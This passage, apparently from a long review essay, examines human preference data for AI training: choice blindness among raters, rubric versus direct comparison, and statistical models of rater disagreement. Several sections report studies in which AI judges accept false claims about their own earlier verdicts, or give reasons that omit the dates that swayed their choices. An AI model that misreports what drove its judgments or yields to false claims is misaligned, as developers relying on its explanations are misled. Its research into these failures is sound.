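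| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One pair of answers addressed why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant picked the answer that explained the connection with Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information".

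### What an unnoticed swap can prove

Both experiments show that people can make up a reason after the fact without realising it, and that developers can't recognise such reasons by their style. The undetected justifications in Wu's study were as long as the genuine ones and took as much time to write.

This does not show that people make up their reasons for ordinary choices. When the response on the page is the one the person chose, a remembered reason and an invented one would both fit it. Johansson and colleagues could not tell the two apart for unswapped faces. They mention the radical view that people usually invent their reasons and only exceptionally report them truthfully, but their experiment can't test it.

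Of the 111 justifications specific enough to match one response, 69 (62%) fitted the original, which is evidence against the radical view. If participants had made up reasons from the page in front of them, their justifications would have fitted the swapped response or neither. Some participants may have barely looked at the second page because they already knew what they wanted to write. They would then have missed the swap and still given an accurate reason.

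However, people who remember the original response may not remember why they chose it. The participant who mentioned the details about Columbus may have recalled them because they were memorable. The 62% may also be too high. AI models sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the sorting by hand. A second group of AI models then re-examined only the justifications that seemed to fit the swapped response, and reclassified 13 of them, so mistakes in the opposite direction were less likely to be found. Wu also did not report how often justifications for unswapped choices happen to fit the rejected response, which would show how many of the 69 matches could be accidental.

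The 9% may understate how much participants noticed. Nine of the 39 people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed at the time and said nothing, or worked it out only when asked.

Many of the pairs were probably close in quality, too. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. If two responses are about equally good, a person can sincerely approve of either, and "clear and informative" may describe both. Participants picked the better response without rating how much better it was, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed more swaps when they had a strong preference.

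Wu sees choice blindness as a threat to the labels as well as the reasons. To estimate the damage, Wu randomly reversed labels in the data used to train two reward models. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model took 33%. But in the choice blindness experiment, the responses were swapped after participants had chosen, so the swaps did not change any recorded choice. Ordinary rating software does not swap responses, and it often keeps both visible while the rater writes. The 91% of swaps that participants did not object to is therefore not an estimate of how many labels or reasons in a dataset are wrong.

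### Does asking for a reason change the choice?

Raters may also choose differently because they have to explain themselves. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert tasters than those who simply rated them. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, some after analysing their reasons and others after rating every attribute of every course. Both exercises moved their choices away from expert opinion. Rating every attribute closely resembles filling in the attribute forms that some preference datasets use.

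Analysing reasons probably drew the students' attention to noticeable but irrelevant details, according to the summary in JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. The same could happen when raters compare AI responses. If one response has a numbered list and the other has a better tone, a rater who must write a justification may lean towards the list because its advantage is easier to describe.

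People who disagree with experts about jam may not be making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that people's attitudes could be better informed after they think about reasons, although they suspect that the change often does harm. Either way, the change would matter for preference data. Users of an AI model seldom have to justify liking an answer, so a model trained on justified choices might learn preferences that its users don't have. Asking for reasons could also hide disagreement, because raters with different tastes might agree more often if they all rely on the same easily stated criterion.

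It is uncertain how far these results apply to raters, because the jam study was small and tasting jam is unlike reading two answers to a question. A direct test would ask a random half of the raters for reasons and compare the two groups' choices on the same pairs. Neither HelpSteer3 nor Wu's study allows this comparison, because all of HelpSteer3's raters wrote justifications and everyone in Wu's study wrote them on half of the trials.

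Asking raters for their reasons only after they have chosen keeps the question from influencing that choice, unless they expect it. The question may still influence later choices. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given the face they had rejected favoured it in later choices.

### Reasons written by AI judges

Developers sometimes use an AI model instead of human raters to compare responses and explain the verdicts. These explanations can't show why two people disagreed, because they are about the model's own verdict. But they are easier to test than a person's, because researchers can give the model the same pair again with one detail changed, without its first answer influencing the second.

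Wu tried a version of the choice-blindness experiment on fifteen AI judges by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. This test was much easier than the one people faced, because the judges' earlier answers, including their reasons, were still in the conversation. When the earlier answer contained only the verdict, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time instead of 1.5%, though six models still rejected nearly all the false claims.

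Other experiments test for influences that the judges leave out of their reasons. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, added invented dates to pairs of answers from an internet forum. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950. With the labels reversed, it picked the first answer 42% of the time. It cited qualities such as clarity and completeness as its reasons, and never mentioned the dates.

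The instructions told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which may partly explain why its explanations left out the date. The HelpSteer3 raters had a similar reason to leave out other factors. Using the date was not necessarily a fault, since a recent date is a sensible reason to trust a factual answer. But a developer who read only the explanations would not have known that the date affected the judge's choices.

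Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six models, all now old, in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. With short stories, where a date is little guide to quality, reversing the date labels moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, yet the model never mentioned the dates. When judging factual answers, two models often mentioned the dates, Gemma in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, but reversing the labels still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points. Mentioning the dates therefore did not remove their influence, and Qwen mentioned them more often than they seem to have changed its verdict.

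In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) compare stated reasons with measured influences more fully. They had twelve models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Fable 5, repeatedly choose one of five invented hotels and give a reason. They varied price, guest rating and other attributes at random to measure how much each one affected the choice, a method known as policy capturing with independent cues. Raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 made a hotel 31.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and raising the price from $129 to $249 made it 30.0 points less likely.

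Baig and colleagues then ranked the attributes by how often each model mentioned them and by how much they mattered. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, so the reasons were a fair guide to the main influences. The mismatches were mostly ones that Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total measured importance, but at most 0.7% of reasons mentioned it. Brand is a plausible reason to choose a hotel, and one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons, although it accounted for only 2.0% of the importance across the models. But counting mentions is a rough measure of stated weight, as it was for the HelpSteer3 justifications.

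In the hotel study, asking the models for a reason before their choice rather than after it changed the measured effects by at most 0.8 percentage points. Both versions required a reason, so this comparison does not show how the models would have chosen without having to give one.

Training can make AI models' reports about their own choices more accurate. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices, and a regression on those choices estimated the weights they were using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute.

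| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights that the trained models used. Its figures are low, so the trained models were not just guessing from common knowledge about what people want in a condo. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The benefit extended to 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

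Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves that way. The options were short lists of attributes, so the results don't show that a model could report which features of a full response swayed it. To train an AI judge in the same way, developers would first need to know how much weight it gives each feature of a full response. They would have to vary the responses on purpose to find out, as Baig and colleagues varied the hotels.

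## How much of a preference can be put into words?

Raters' reasons can omit the criterion that decided a choice, even when someone else could easily state it. In PRISM, for example, length had the strongest association with the scores, but no survey question mentioned it, although length is easy to describe. Such a criterion is *unstated*. A criterion is *unstatable* if nobody, including researchers, can write it down well enough for another reader to apply. An editor may reliably recognise a distinctive voice but be unable to write instructions that would let a stranger pick the same stories.

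Better questions or a regression on a rater's choices can reveal criteria the rater hasn't stated. Neither would help with criteria that can't be put into words, which a developer could learn only from the choices themselves. Tests of self-insight don't show how common such criteria are, because they compare raters' statements with cues that researchers have already put into words. Researchers can find out more by setting aside the raters' accounts, gathering the best written criteria they can find, and checking how often these fail to predict people's choices.

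### Programs, written criteria and the rest

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this with 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. They didn't ask anyone to compare texts. They used decisions people had already made, such as accepting a paper, putting an article on a homepage or upvoting a joke. They describe the preference for a text X as a sum:

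P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is the part of a preference that a program can check, such as whether a code change makes a test fail. A is the additional part covered by written criteria that take judgment to apply, such as "no stumbles read aloud". T is the rest of the shared preference, and ε contains noise and personal preference.

To measure the parts, Spangher and colleagues trained three models for each kind of decision. One model received only the results of the programs. A second also received an AI judge's scores for each text on the written criteria. The *full model* read the text itself and learned directly from people's decisions.

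Spangher and colleagues used algorithms to find most of the criteria. In one method, an AI model generated criteria to explain people's decisions about texts, then generated more after being shown which texts those criteria misjudged. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

Each model's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that wasn't preferred. Guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. Programs and written criteria therefore achieved (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing. The last column below gives this share for other decisions.

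| Decision | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage placement of news articles | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Agencies' responses to public comments | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
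| Citations of AI conference papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues estimate that 85% or more of a preference can be put into words in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humor, fiction and academia. They had expected preferences about humor to be among the hardest to put into words.

The part of a preference that the criteria leave out affects which texts a model would choose. When the criteria and the full model picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For stories, it was right 1.5 times as often.

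### Criteria that the search missed

The full model's lead may only mean that the algorithms overlooked some good criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of the missing ones with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see:

missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

For story upvotes, the search improved AUC by 0.015. In its last round, 36.7% of the proposed criteria were new, and the search had already found the other 63.3%. If the criteria it hasn't found add no more AUC relative to their share of proposals than those it has, they would add at most 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. That would raise the AUC from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

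This reasoning depends on a search finding the most valuable criteria early. A single rare but very useful criterion could invalidate it, although for story upvotes that criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search. Spangher and colleagues tested the estimate by cutting searches short and comparing it with what the later rounds found. In a footnote they write that the estimate held at all 30 cut-off points, but their detailed results show that it held at 18, with most of the failures early in a search.

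In a harder test, Spangher and colleagues added criteria from three other published search methods to their own. The improvement exceeded the estimated maximum on 10 of 13 tasks. For story upvotes, the AUC rose to 0.703, an increase more than four times the maximum given by the formula. When both these criteria and the estimate were included, the average share that words failed to capture fell from 38% to 21%, and on two tasks it fell to almost zero.

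The formula therefore seems to give a limit only on what the same algorithms would find if they kept searching. A different algorithm can find more. An experienced editor might too, but Spangher and colleagues did not ask any expert to write criteria for these decisions.

### What the remainder contains

Part of the full model's lead may have nothing to do with taste. The time and order in which people posted their stories predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than any model based on the stories' text. The text could contain traces of time and order that help a model predict upvotes. Among stories posted at similar points in the queue, the full model's lead was about 30% smaller. When Spangher and colleagues subtracted the influence of every feature they suspected of being irrelevant, the full model did no better than the criteria on 10 of 13 tasks, though it still did better on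 stories. They consider this correction too severe because a suspect feature, such as length, can also reflect quality.

Much of what the criteria miss in preferences between stories can be put into words. An AI model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes or the criteria. A new model trained on these descriptions and the votes reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories. The descriptions kept about 77% of the full stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, reducing them to plot summaries with no praise or blame made almost no difference.

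Readers' preferences therefore depended largely on features that are easy to describe in a particular story, but a general rule connecting such descriptions to votes was missing. A rater's comment on one response could likewise be informative even if the rater cannot say what makes responses good in general.

Other criteria are easy to state but hard to apply. An AI judge that saw one joke at a time called 99% of them "overused", because it had no other jokes to compare them with. One of the best criteria for jokes was how likely a joke was to spread. Applying it takes an unstated sense of what people share, so how much the words capture depends on who reads them.

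These results don't measure how much of the *disagreement* between raters could be explained in words. Most of the decisions were collective, and the formula puts personal preference into ε along with the noise. Suppose half of a site's readers upvote only sad stories and the other half only funny ones. Each reader's rule fits in one sentence, but the vote totals would not reveal it. If instead all readers love a voice that nobody can describe, T is large even though they never disagree about it. The results concern how far words can express shared taste, and a rater's personal taste could be easier or harder to state.

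Spangher and colleagues found that the full model's lead tends to grow with the number of people behind a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). They connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups hold some knowledge collectively, in norms that change too often for anyone to write down. But the number of people leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained, and they do not claim to have shown that the remainder is knowledge of this kind.

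### Finding criteria without asking raters

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted readable criteria directly from preference data. They used a model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one response's numbers from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from a few features at a time. It learned 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active in any one pair.

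Next, an AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another AI model applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the results correlate significantly with the feature. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a response, with length held constant.

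Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Using only the features, they predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full responses. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

That figure could be too high as a measure of what words can capture, because the predictions use the exact strength of each feature, which a description of a few words only approximates. It could also be too low, because the method loses some information when it turns responses into numbers. The features achieved 84% of the improvement possible with those numbers.

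Some of the features had large effects:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
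| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

No one would expect the sustainability result from guidelines that rank helpfulness, correctness and clarity, like those for HelpSteer3. The two PRISM results would also be hard to obtain by asking in a survey whether an AI model should give opinions, since participants tended to reject responses that declined to give opinions as well as responses that were too definite.

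On LMArena, a website where users vote between models' answers, users who voted against a refusal often favoured toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain on a safety test with no loss in general performance. They found and repaired the problem without asking voters for their reasons.

The method can only find preferences about things that vary within pairs. PRISM's responses came from different models and often differed in tone or in whether they answered at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses that were meant to express different values, so the features found there are mostly about content. The effects are associations averaged over everyone in a dataset. They don't show that a feature caused anyone's choice, or which raters would disagree about it.

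Movva and colleagues compared the features with the reasons some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Raters were therefore often describing real differences between the responses. But a feature is active whenever the responses differ on it, whether or not anyone cares about that difference, so a match doesn't show that the stated reason decided the choice.

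### Scoring by criteria or comparing directly

Explicit criteria can also change how well people judge. For *JudgmentBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, following instructions that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers then evaluated the answers. On some tasks they scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points that legal experts had written for that task. On others they picked the better of two answers.

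| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Pooling makes the contrast look much larger than it is for individual judgments. There were about 17 direct comparisons for each pair of quality levels within a task. If each is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores also removes random errors, but if the rubric gives the better answer fewer points on average, adding more lawyers' scores will not correct the ranking.

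The result is weak evidence that legal quality can't be put into words, because the researchers had created the quality levels from written criteria. A rubric that covered the same six dimensions might have recovered the order much better. The experts' rubrics were apparently too coarse to capture these differences. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, as when both answers earned the point for mentioning a deadline. When there was no tie, the better answer usually scored higher. Removing the penalties for mistakes and irrelevant material substantially improved GPT-5.4's ranking of the answers when it applied the rubrics, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

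An even simpler written criterion, "pick the longer answer," would have beaten both methods, because the higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers seem to have responded to length as well. In 300 repeated comparisons, they chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but only 43.7% of the time after the researchers replaced the weaker answer with an even longer one. If length helped the excellent answer in the original pairs as much as it hurt it in the new ones, length accounts for half of this 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answer originally beat chance. Some of this apparent effect of length may instead reflect real differences in quality.

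The two methods differed in more than their use of criteria, because lawyers with a rubric also scored answers one at a time, which people tend to do less reliably than comparing two. Having lawyers compare two answers on each criterion would separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of scoring answers one at a time.

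## How can disagreement between raters be divided into its sources?

Counting conflicting choices does not show how much raters' criteria differ. Raters who share every criterion can still choose differently, because people apply their own criteria inconsistently. Raters with different criteria can also agree. For example, if one wants accuracy and the other wants detail, both will pick a response that is more accurate and more detailed. In the 1960s, psychologists extended the lens model from one person to two, which let them separate differences in criteria from inconsistency in applying them.

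### An equation for two raters

Suppose two raters score the same responses, and researchers fit a policy to each rater's scores using the same cues. Each score is then the sum of the part that the rater's policy predicts and a remainder. Rescaling each rater's scores to a variance of 1 simplifies the arithmetic. The rater's consistency, R, is the correlation between the actual and predicted scores, so the predicted part has variance R² and standard deviation R. The remainder has variance 1 − R² and standard deviation √(1 − R²).

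The correlation between the two raters' scores is now the sum of four covariances. Two of them pair one rater's predicted part with the other rater's remainder. These are zero, because a regression leaves a remainder that does not correlate with any of the cues, and a predicted score is only a weighted sum of cues. That leaves the covariance between the two predicted parts and the covariance between the two remainders. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so

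r₁₂ = G R₁ R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

- r₁₂ is the agreement between the raters, measured as the correlation between their scores.
- G is the similarity of their policies, measured as the correlation between their predicted scores.
- R₁ and R₂ are the consistency of each rater.
- C is the correlation between their remainders.

If C is zero, agreement equals G × R₁ × R₂. Two raters with identical policies (G = 1) and a consistency of 0.8 each, the average that Karelaia and Hogarth found, would have scores that correlate at only 0.64. Two raters with less similar policies (G = 0.79) but higher consistency (R = 0.9 each) would have the same correlation. If the scores are normally distributed, the two raters in either pair would prefer the same response about 72% of the time.

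A developer should treat these cases differently. Averaging many labels from the raters with identical policies would cancel their random variation and recover the policy they share, but for the raters with different policies it would produce a compromise that might suit neither of them.

Having raters judge the same items twice can distinguish the two cases. If the remainders are random, a rater's scores from the two occasions should correlate at R². The less consistent raters' scores would correlate at 0.64 both across occasions and between raters. The more consistent raters' scores would correlate at 0.81 across occasions but only 0.64 between raters. Dividing the correlation between raters by the correlation across occasions gives G, which is 1 in the first case and 0.79 in the second.

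C is harder to interpret, as Dhami and Olsson (2008) note in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, because it covers everything the fitted policies leave out. Suppose some responses contain jokes and the researchers did not measure humor. If both raters like jokes, C might be 0.5, which would raise the agreement between the less consistent raters from 0.64 to 0.82. If one likes jokes and the other dislikes them, C might be −0.5, and agreement would fall to 0.46. Written reasons are useful here because researchers can learn from a comment about a joke that humor is a cue to add.

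G also depends on the responses. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about length. G is then the correlation between accuracy and length in those responses. If G is 0.8 and both raters have an R of 0.9, their agreement is about 0.65. If the developers then train a model that writes short, accurate answers, that correlation could drop to zero, and so would the raters' agreement, although neither of them has changed. Berndt Brehmer, a psychologist who studied this kind of conflict, similarly found in 1975 that people agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though their policies had moved less towards each other.

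### Conflict between people who agree

Kenneth Hammond, who had brought the lens model into research on judgment, proposed in 1965 that people can be in conflict merely because they think differently about a problem, even when their interests don't clash. Dhami and Olsson review the experiments that followed. In the standard design, researchers separately train two people to rely on different cues when making predictions. The two then work on new problems, unaware that their training differed. For each problem, they judge alone, share their answers, discuss them until they agree on a joint answer, and then privately revise their own.

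Brehmer found in 1969 that people's policies became more alike during such experiments, but they still disagreed nearly as much because they applied those policies less consistently. For example, if G rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while each person's R falls from 0.9 to 0.67, agreement stays at 0.40. Brehmer later explained the loss of consistency by showing that people gave up their old policy faster than they took up a new one. Raters face a similar change when guidelines require them to replace their own standards with official ones, so training could bring their policies closer together without making their choices agree much more.

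People in such a conflict are likely to misunderstand it. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, quote Brehmer's warning that people who can find no systematic difference between their policies will suspect each other of hidden motives. They also describe a study of a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. Three negotiators from each side re-enacted the bargaining by rating 25 possible contracts that differed on four issues, such as the wage increase. Each negotiator also stated how much weight they gave each issue and how much they thought a counterpart on the other side gave it. The stated weights did not closely match the weights fitted to the ratings, although the fitted weights must have been rough, with only six people and about six contracts per issue. The negotiators were confident that they understood their counterparts, but they were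 wrong, even after years of bargaining.

Even professionals can be very inconsistent. In another study that Doherty and colleagues report, 16 insurance managers judged 200 job applicants. The managers' consistency (R) ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If C were zero, agreement between the least and most consistent managers would have been only 0.32, even with identical policies. Averaging all the managers' judgments gave an R of 0.74, higher than any individual's, because much of the random variation cancelled out. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, conclude from research with the lens model that inconsistency usually limits the quality of judgments more than bias does.

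### Noise or an honest difference of opinion

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide disagreement in a different way. They define noise as "unwanted variability in judgments", and *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to cancer treatment, summarises its main formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

*Level noise* is the difference between people's average judgments, as when one rater scores everything ten points higher than another. *Pattern noise* is the difference in how they respond to particular cases. Part of it is stable, as when a rater always marks down long responses, and the rest is *occasion noise*, as when a rater marks them down only when tired. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance and the rest is noise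 of these kinds.

Level noise matters when raters give scores, but it cancels out when they choose between two responses, because a generous rater is generous to both. It does not affect the two-rater equation either, since correlations are unaffected by differences in averages. Doherty and colleagues match the rest of the book's scheme to the lens model, with stable pattern noise corresponding to a person's policy and 1 − R² estimating occasion noise.

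That estimate can be much too high if a weighted sum describes the person's policy poorly. For the second of Hoffman's two judges, 1 − R² would put occasion noise at 31% of the variance in the judgments, but repeated judgments show that only about 16% was random. The other 15% came from something stable that the weighted sum missed.

Doherty and colleagues object more strongly to calling a person's policy "noise". They argue that differences in policy reflect people's goals, values and experience, and are often honest differences of opinion. They also point out that G has no counterpart in the book. Kahneman and colleagues recommend a *noise audit*, in which many people judge the same cases independently. This measures how much people disagree, but does not show which cues they weight differently.

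The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, a US agency, did both after noticing that trucking companies received different fines for identical violations. In 2005 it asked investigators from across the country to set fines for the same cases, and a team that included one of the three critics of *Noise* fitted a policy to each investigator's answers. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed and hadn't known that they weighted the legal criteria differently. They discussed these differences and eventually agreed on a single formula, which the agency put into its software.

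A single formula makes sense for fines because companies that commit the same violation should pay the same amount. Two users of an AI model have no such reason to want the same answers. In preference data, whether variation is unwanted depends on its source and on the question. Variation that comes from a lasting taste for short answers is worth keeping, but disagreement about whether a date is correct usually isn't. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined the second kind. It found considerable noise in the labels of two common-sense tests, and the noise was often enough to change the measured performance of people and of ChatGPT by a statistically significant amount.

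### Weights that vary between people and occasions

The two-rater equation is about scores. For choices between two responses, researchers can start from the logistic formula for policy capturing and let its weights vary:

weight of cue k for rater i on occasion t = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ + uᵢₖ + vᵢₖₜ

βₖ is the weight that raters share. γₖSᵢₖ is the part that the rater's stated priorities predict, as in the analysis of PRISM by Chen and colleagues. uᵢₖ is a stable personal remainder, a lasting taste that the rater's statements do not predict. vᵢₖₜ is how far the weight departs from the rater's usual one on a particular occasion.

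Apart from the term for stated priorities, this is the model that Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019) describe in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*. Researchers use such models to forecast demand, among other things. They usually leave out v, and so assume that a person's tastes never change. Krueger and colleagues include it because people may work out what they want only when they have to choose.

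Suppose response A is one unit longer than response B and otherwise equal. The table gives invented weights for two raters. The first rater said that detail was less important to them than average.

| Part of the weight on length | Rater 1, usually | Rater 1, today | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all raters (β) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predicted by stated priorities (γS) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
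| Stable personal remainder (u) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Today's departure (v) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of picking the longer response | 45% | 57% | 65% |

The raters' usual weights differ by 0.8, but stated priorities account for only 0.2 of this, even though Rater 1's statement is accurate. Today the difference is only 0.3, perhaps because the topic is unfamiliar and Rater 1 wants more explanation. A developer who had only today's choices would underestimate how much the raters' tastes differ.

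Estimating each part of the weight requires different data. Choices from many raters are enough to estimate β if the cues vary independently. To estimate γ, researchers also need each rater's priorities, preferably stated before the rater sees any responses. To estimate u, they need choices from the same person on several occasions, because a taste that appears in only one session may be temporary.

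Estimating v also requires several choices within each session. If a rater favors long responses throughout Monday's session and short ones throughout Thursday's, the rater's weight on length has probably changed. With only one choice per session, a temporary change in weights is very hard to distinguish from the randomness already in the logistic formula. Chen and colleagues could separate the two for PRISM participants as a group, but not for each participant individually.

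The estimation method can also affect the result. Krueger and colleagues found that one way of writing their model severely underestimated the differences between people when fitted with a fast approximation. A mathematically equivalent version avoided the problem. Tests on simulated raters can reveal such errors in models of rater disagreement.

Another difficulty is that no number of choices can separate a rater's weights from how randomly the rater chooses. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices reveal only the product of a person's weights and a *scale*, which is larger when the person chooses less randomly. A rater with weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for length and a scale of 0.5 makes the same choices, on average, as a rater with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a scale of 1. Someone who chooses erratically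 therefore looks like someone who cares little about any of the cues.

The ratio between the weights is 2 to 1 for both raters, so it is safer to compare policies by their ratios. Hess and Rose also warn against models in which the weights of different cues vary independently between people. If some people choose more randomly, all their weights shrink together, and a model that does not allow for this will probably exaggerate differences in taste.

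Repeated choices don't distinguish erratic raters from raters who care little, because both will often change their minds. But they can reveal a missing cue. If a rater's fitted weights are all small and the rater makes the same choices a week later, something stable must be driving those choices. Hess and Rose think that measurements other than choices could help separate scale from weights. A rating of how strongly someone prefers a response might help, although raters may use the rating scale differently.

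### What fitted weights can miss

Raters may give a criterion the same weight but understand it differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use "helpful" as an example. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three could truthfully say they chose the more helpful response, and all three could make the same choices a month later, so repeated judgments cannot reveal this source of disagreement.

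Raters who care equally about helpfulness can still disagree about what is helpful. A regression on cues would probably show this as a difference in weights, since one rater would reward facts and another sympathy. Attribute ratings can help distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. If two raters both say that helpfulness decided their choice, but one rates the same response 90 for helpfulness and the other rates it 40, they disagree about what is helpful, not about how much helpfulness matters. Written explanations may then show what each rater means by the word.

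Ghafouri and colleagues say that developers should respond to a misunderstanding by improving the question, and to a real difference in values by adapting the model to different people. The two can overlap, since a rater who thinks "help" means comfort may be expressing a view about what people need from an assistant. Developers can check for this by defining "help" and asking again. If the raters then agree about which response is more informative but still prefer different ones, the definition has not removed the disagreement.

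Raters may also read the request differently, as they did with the request to pretend to be a database server. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. It divides the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies and situational noise. A rater's weights describe that person's choices over many requests, so they cannot show that two raters with the same tastes disagreed about one request because each had a different user in mind. This makes the separate term for the item useful. If raters who usually agree split over a particular request, and make the same choices when asked again later, the wording is a likely cause. The most direct check is to ask them what they think the user wanted.

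Raters with identical policies can also disagree when one notices an error that another overlooks. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 requests and their responses to see what raters read. Participants moved the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each pair was judged by three of the 300 participants.

Participants often stopped before the end of a response. On average they skipped 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. Some had probably seen enough to decide, but others may have missed something that would have changed their minds. These records can rule out some reasons, because a rater who never uncovered the last paragraph cannot have rejected the response for an error there.

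Reading behavior is less useful for explaining why raters disagree. Those who disagreed had uncovered almost the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%), so incomplete reading does not generally explain the disagreement. They read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as indecision. But simply returning to a text was more common among raters who agreed, so re-reading can be a sign of either care or doubt.

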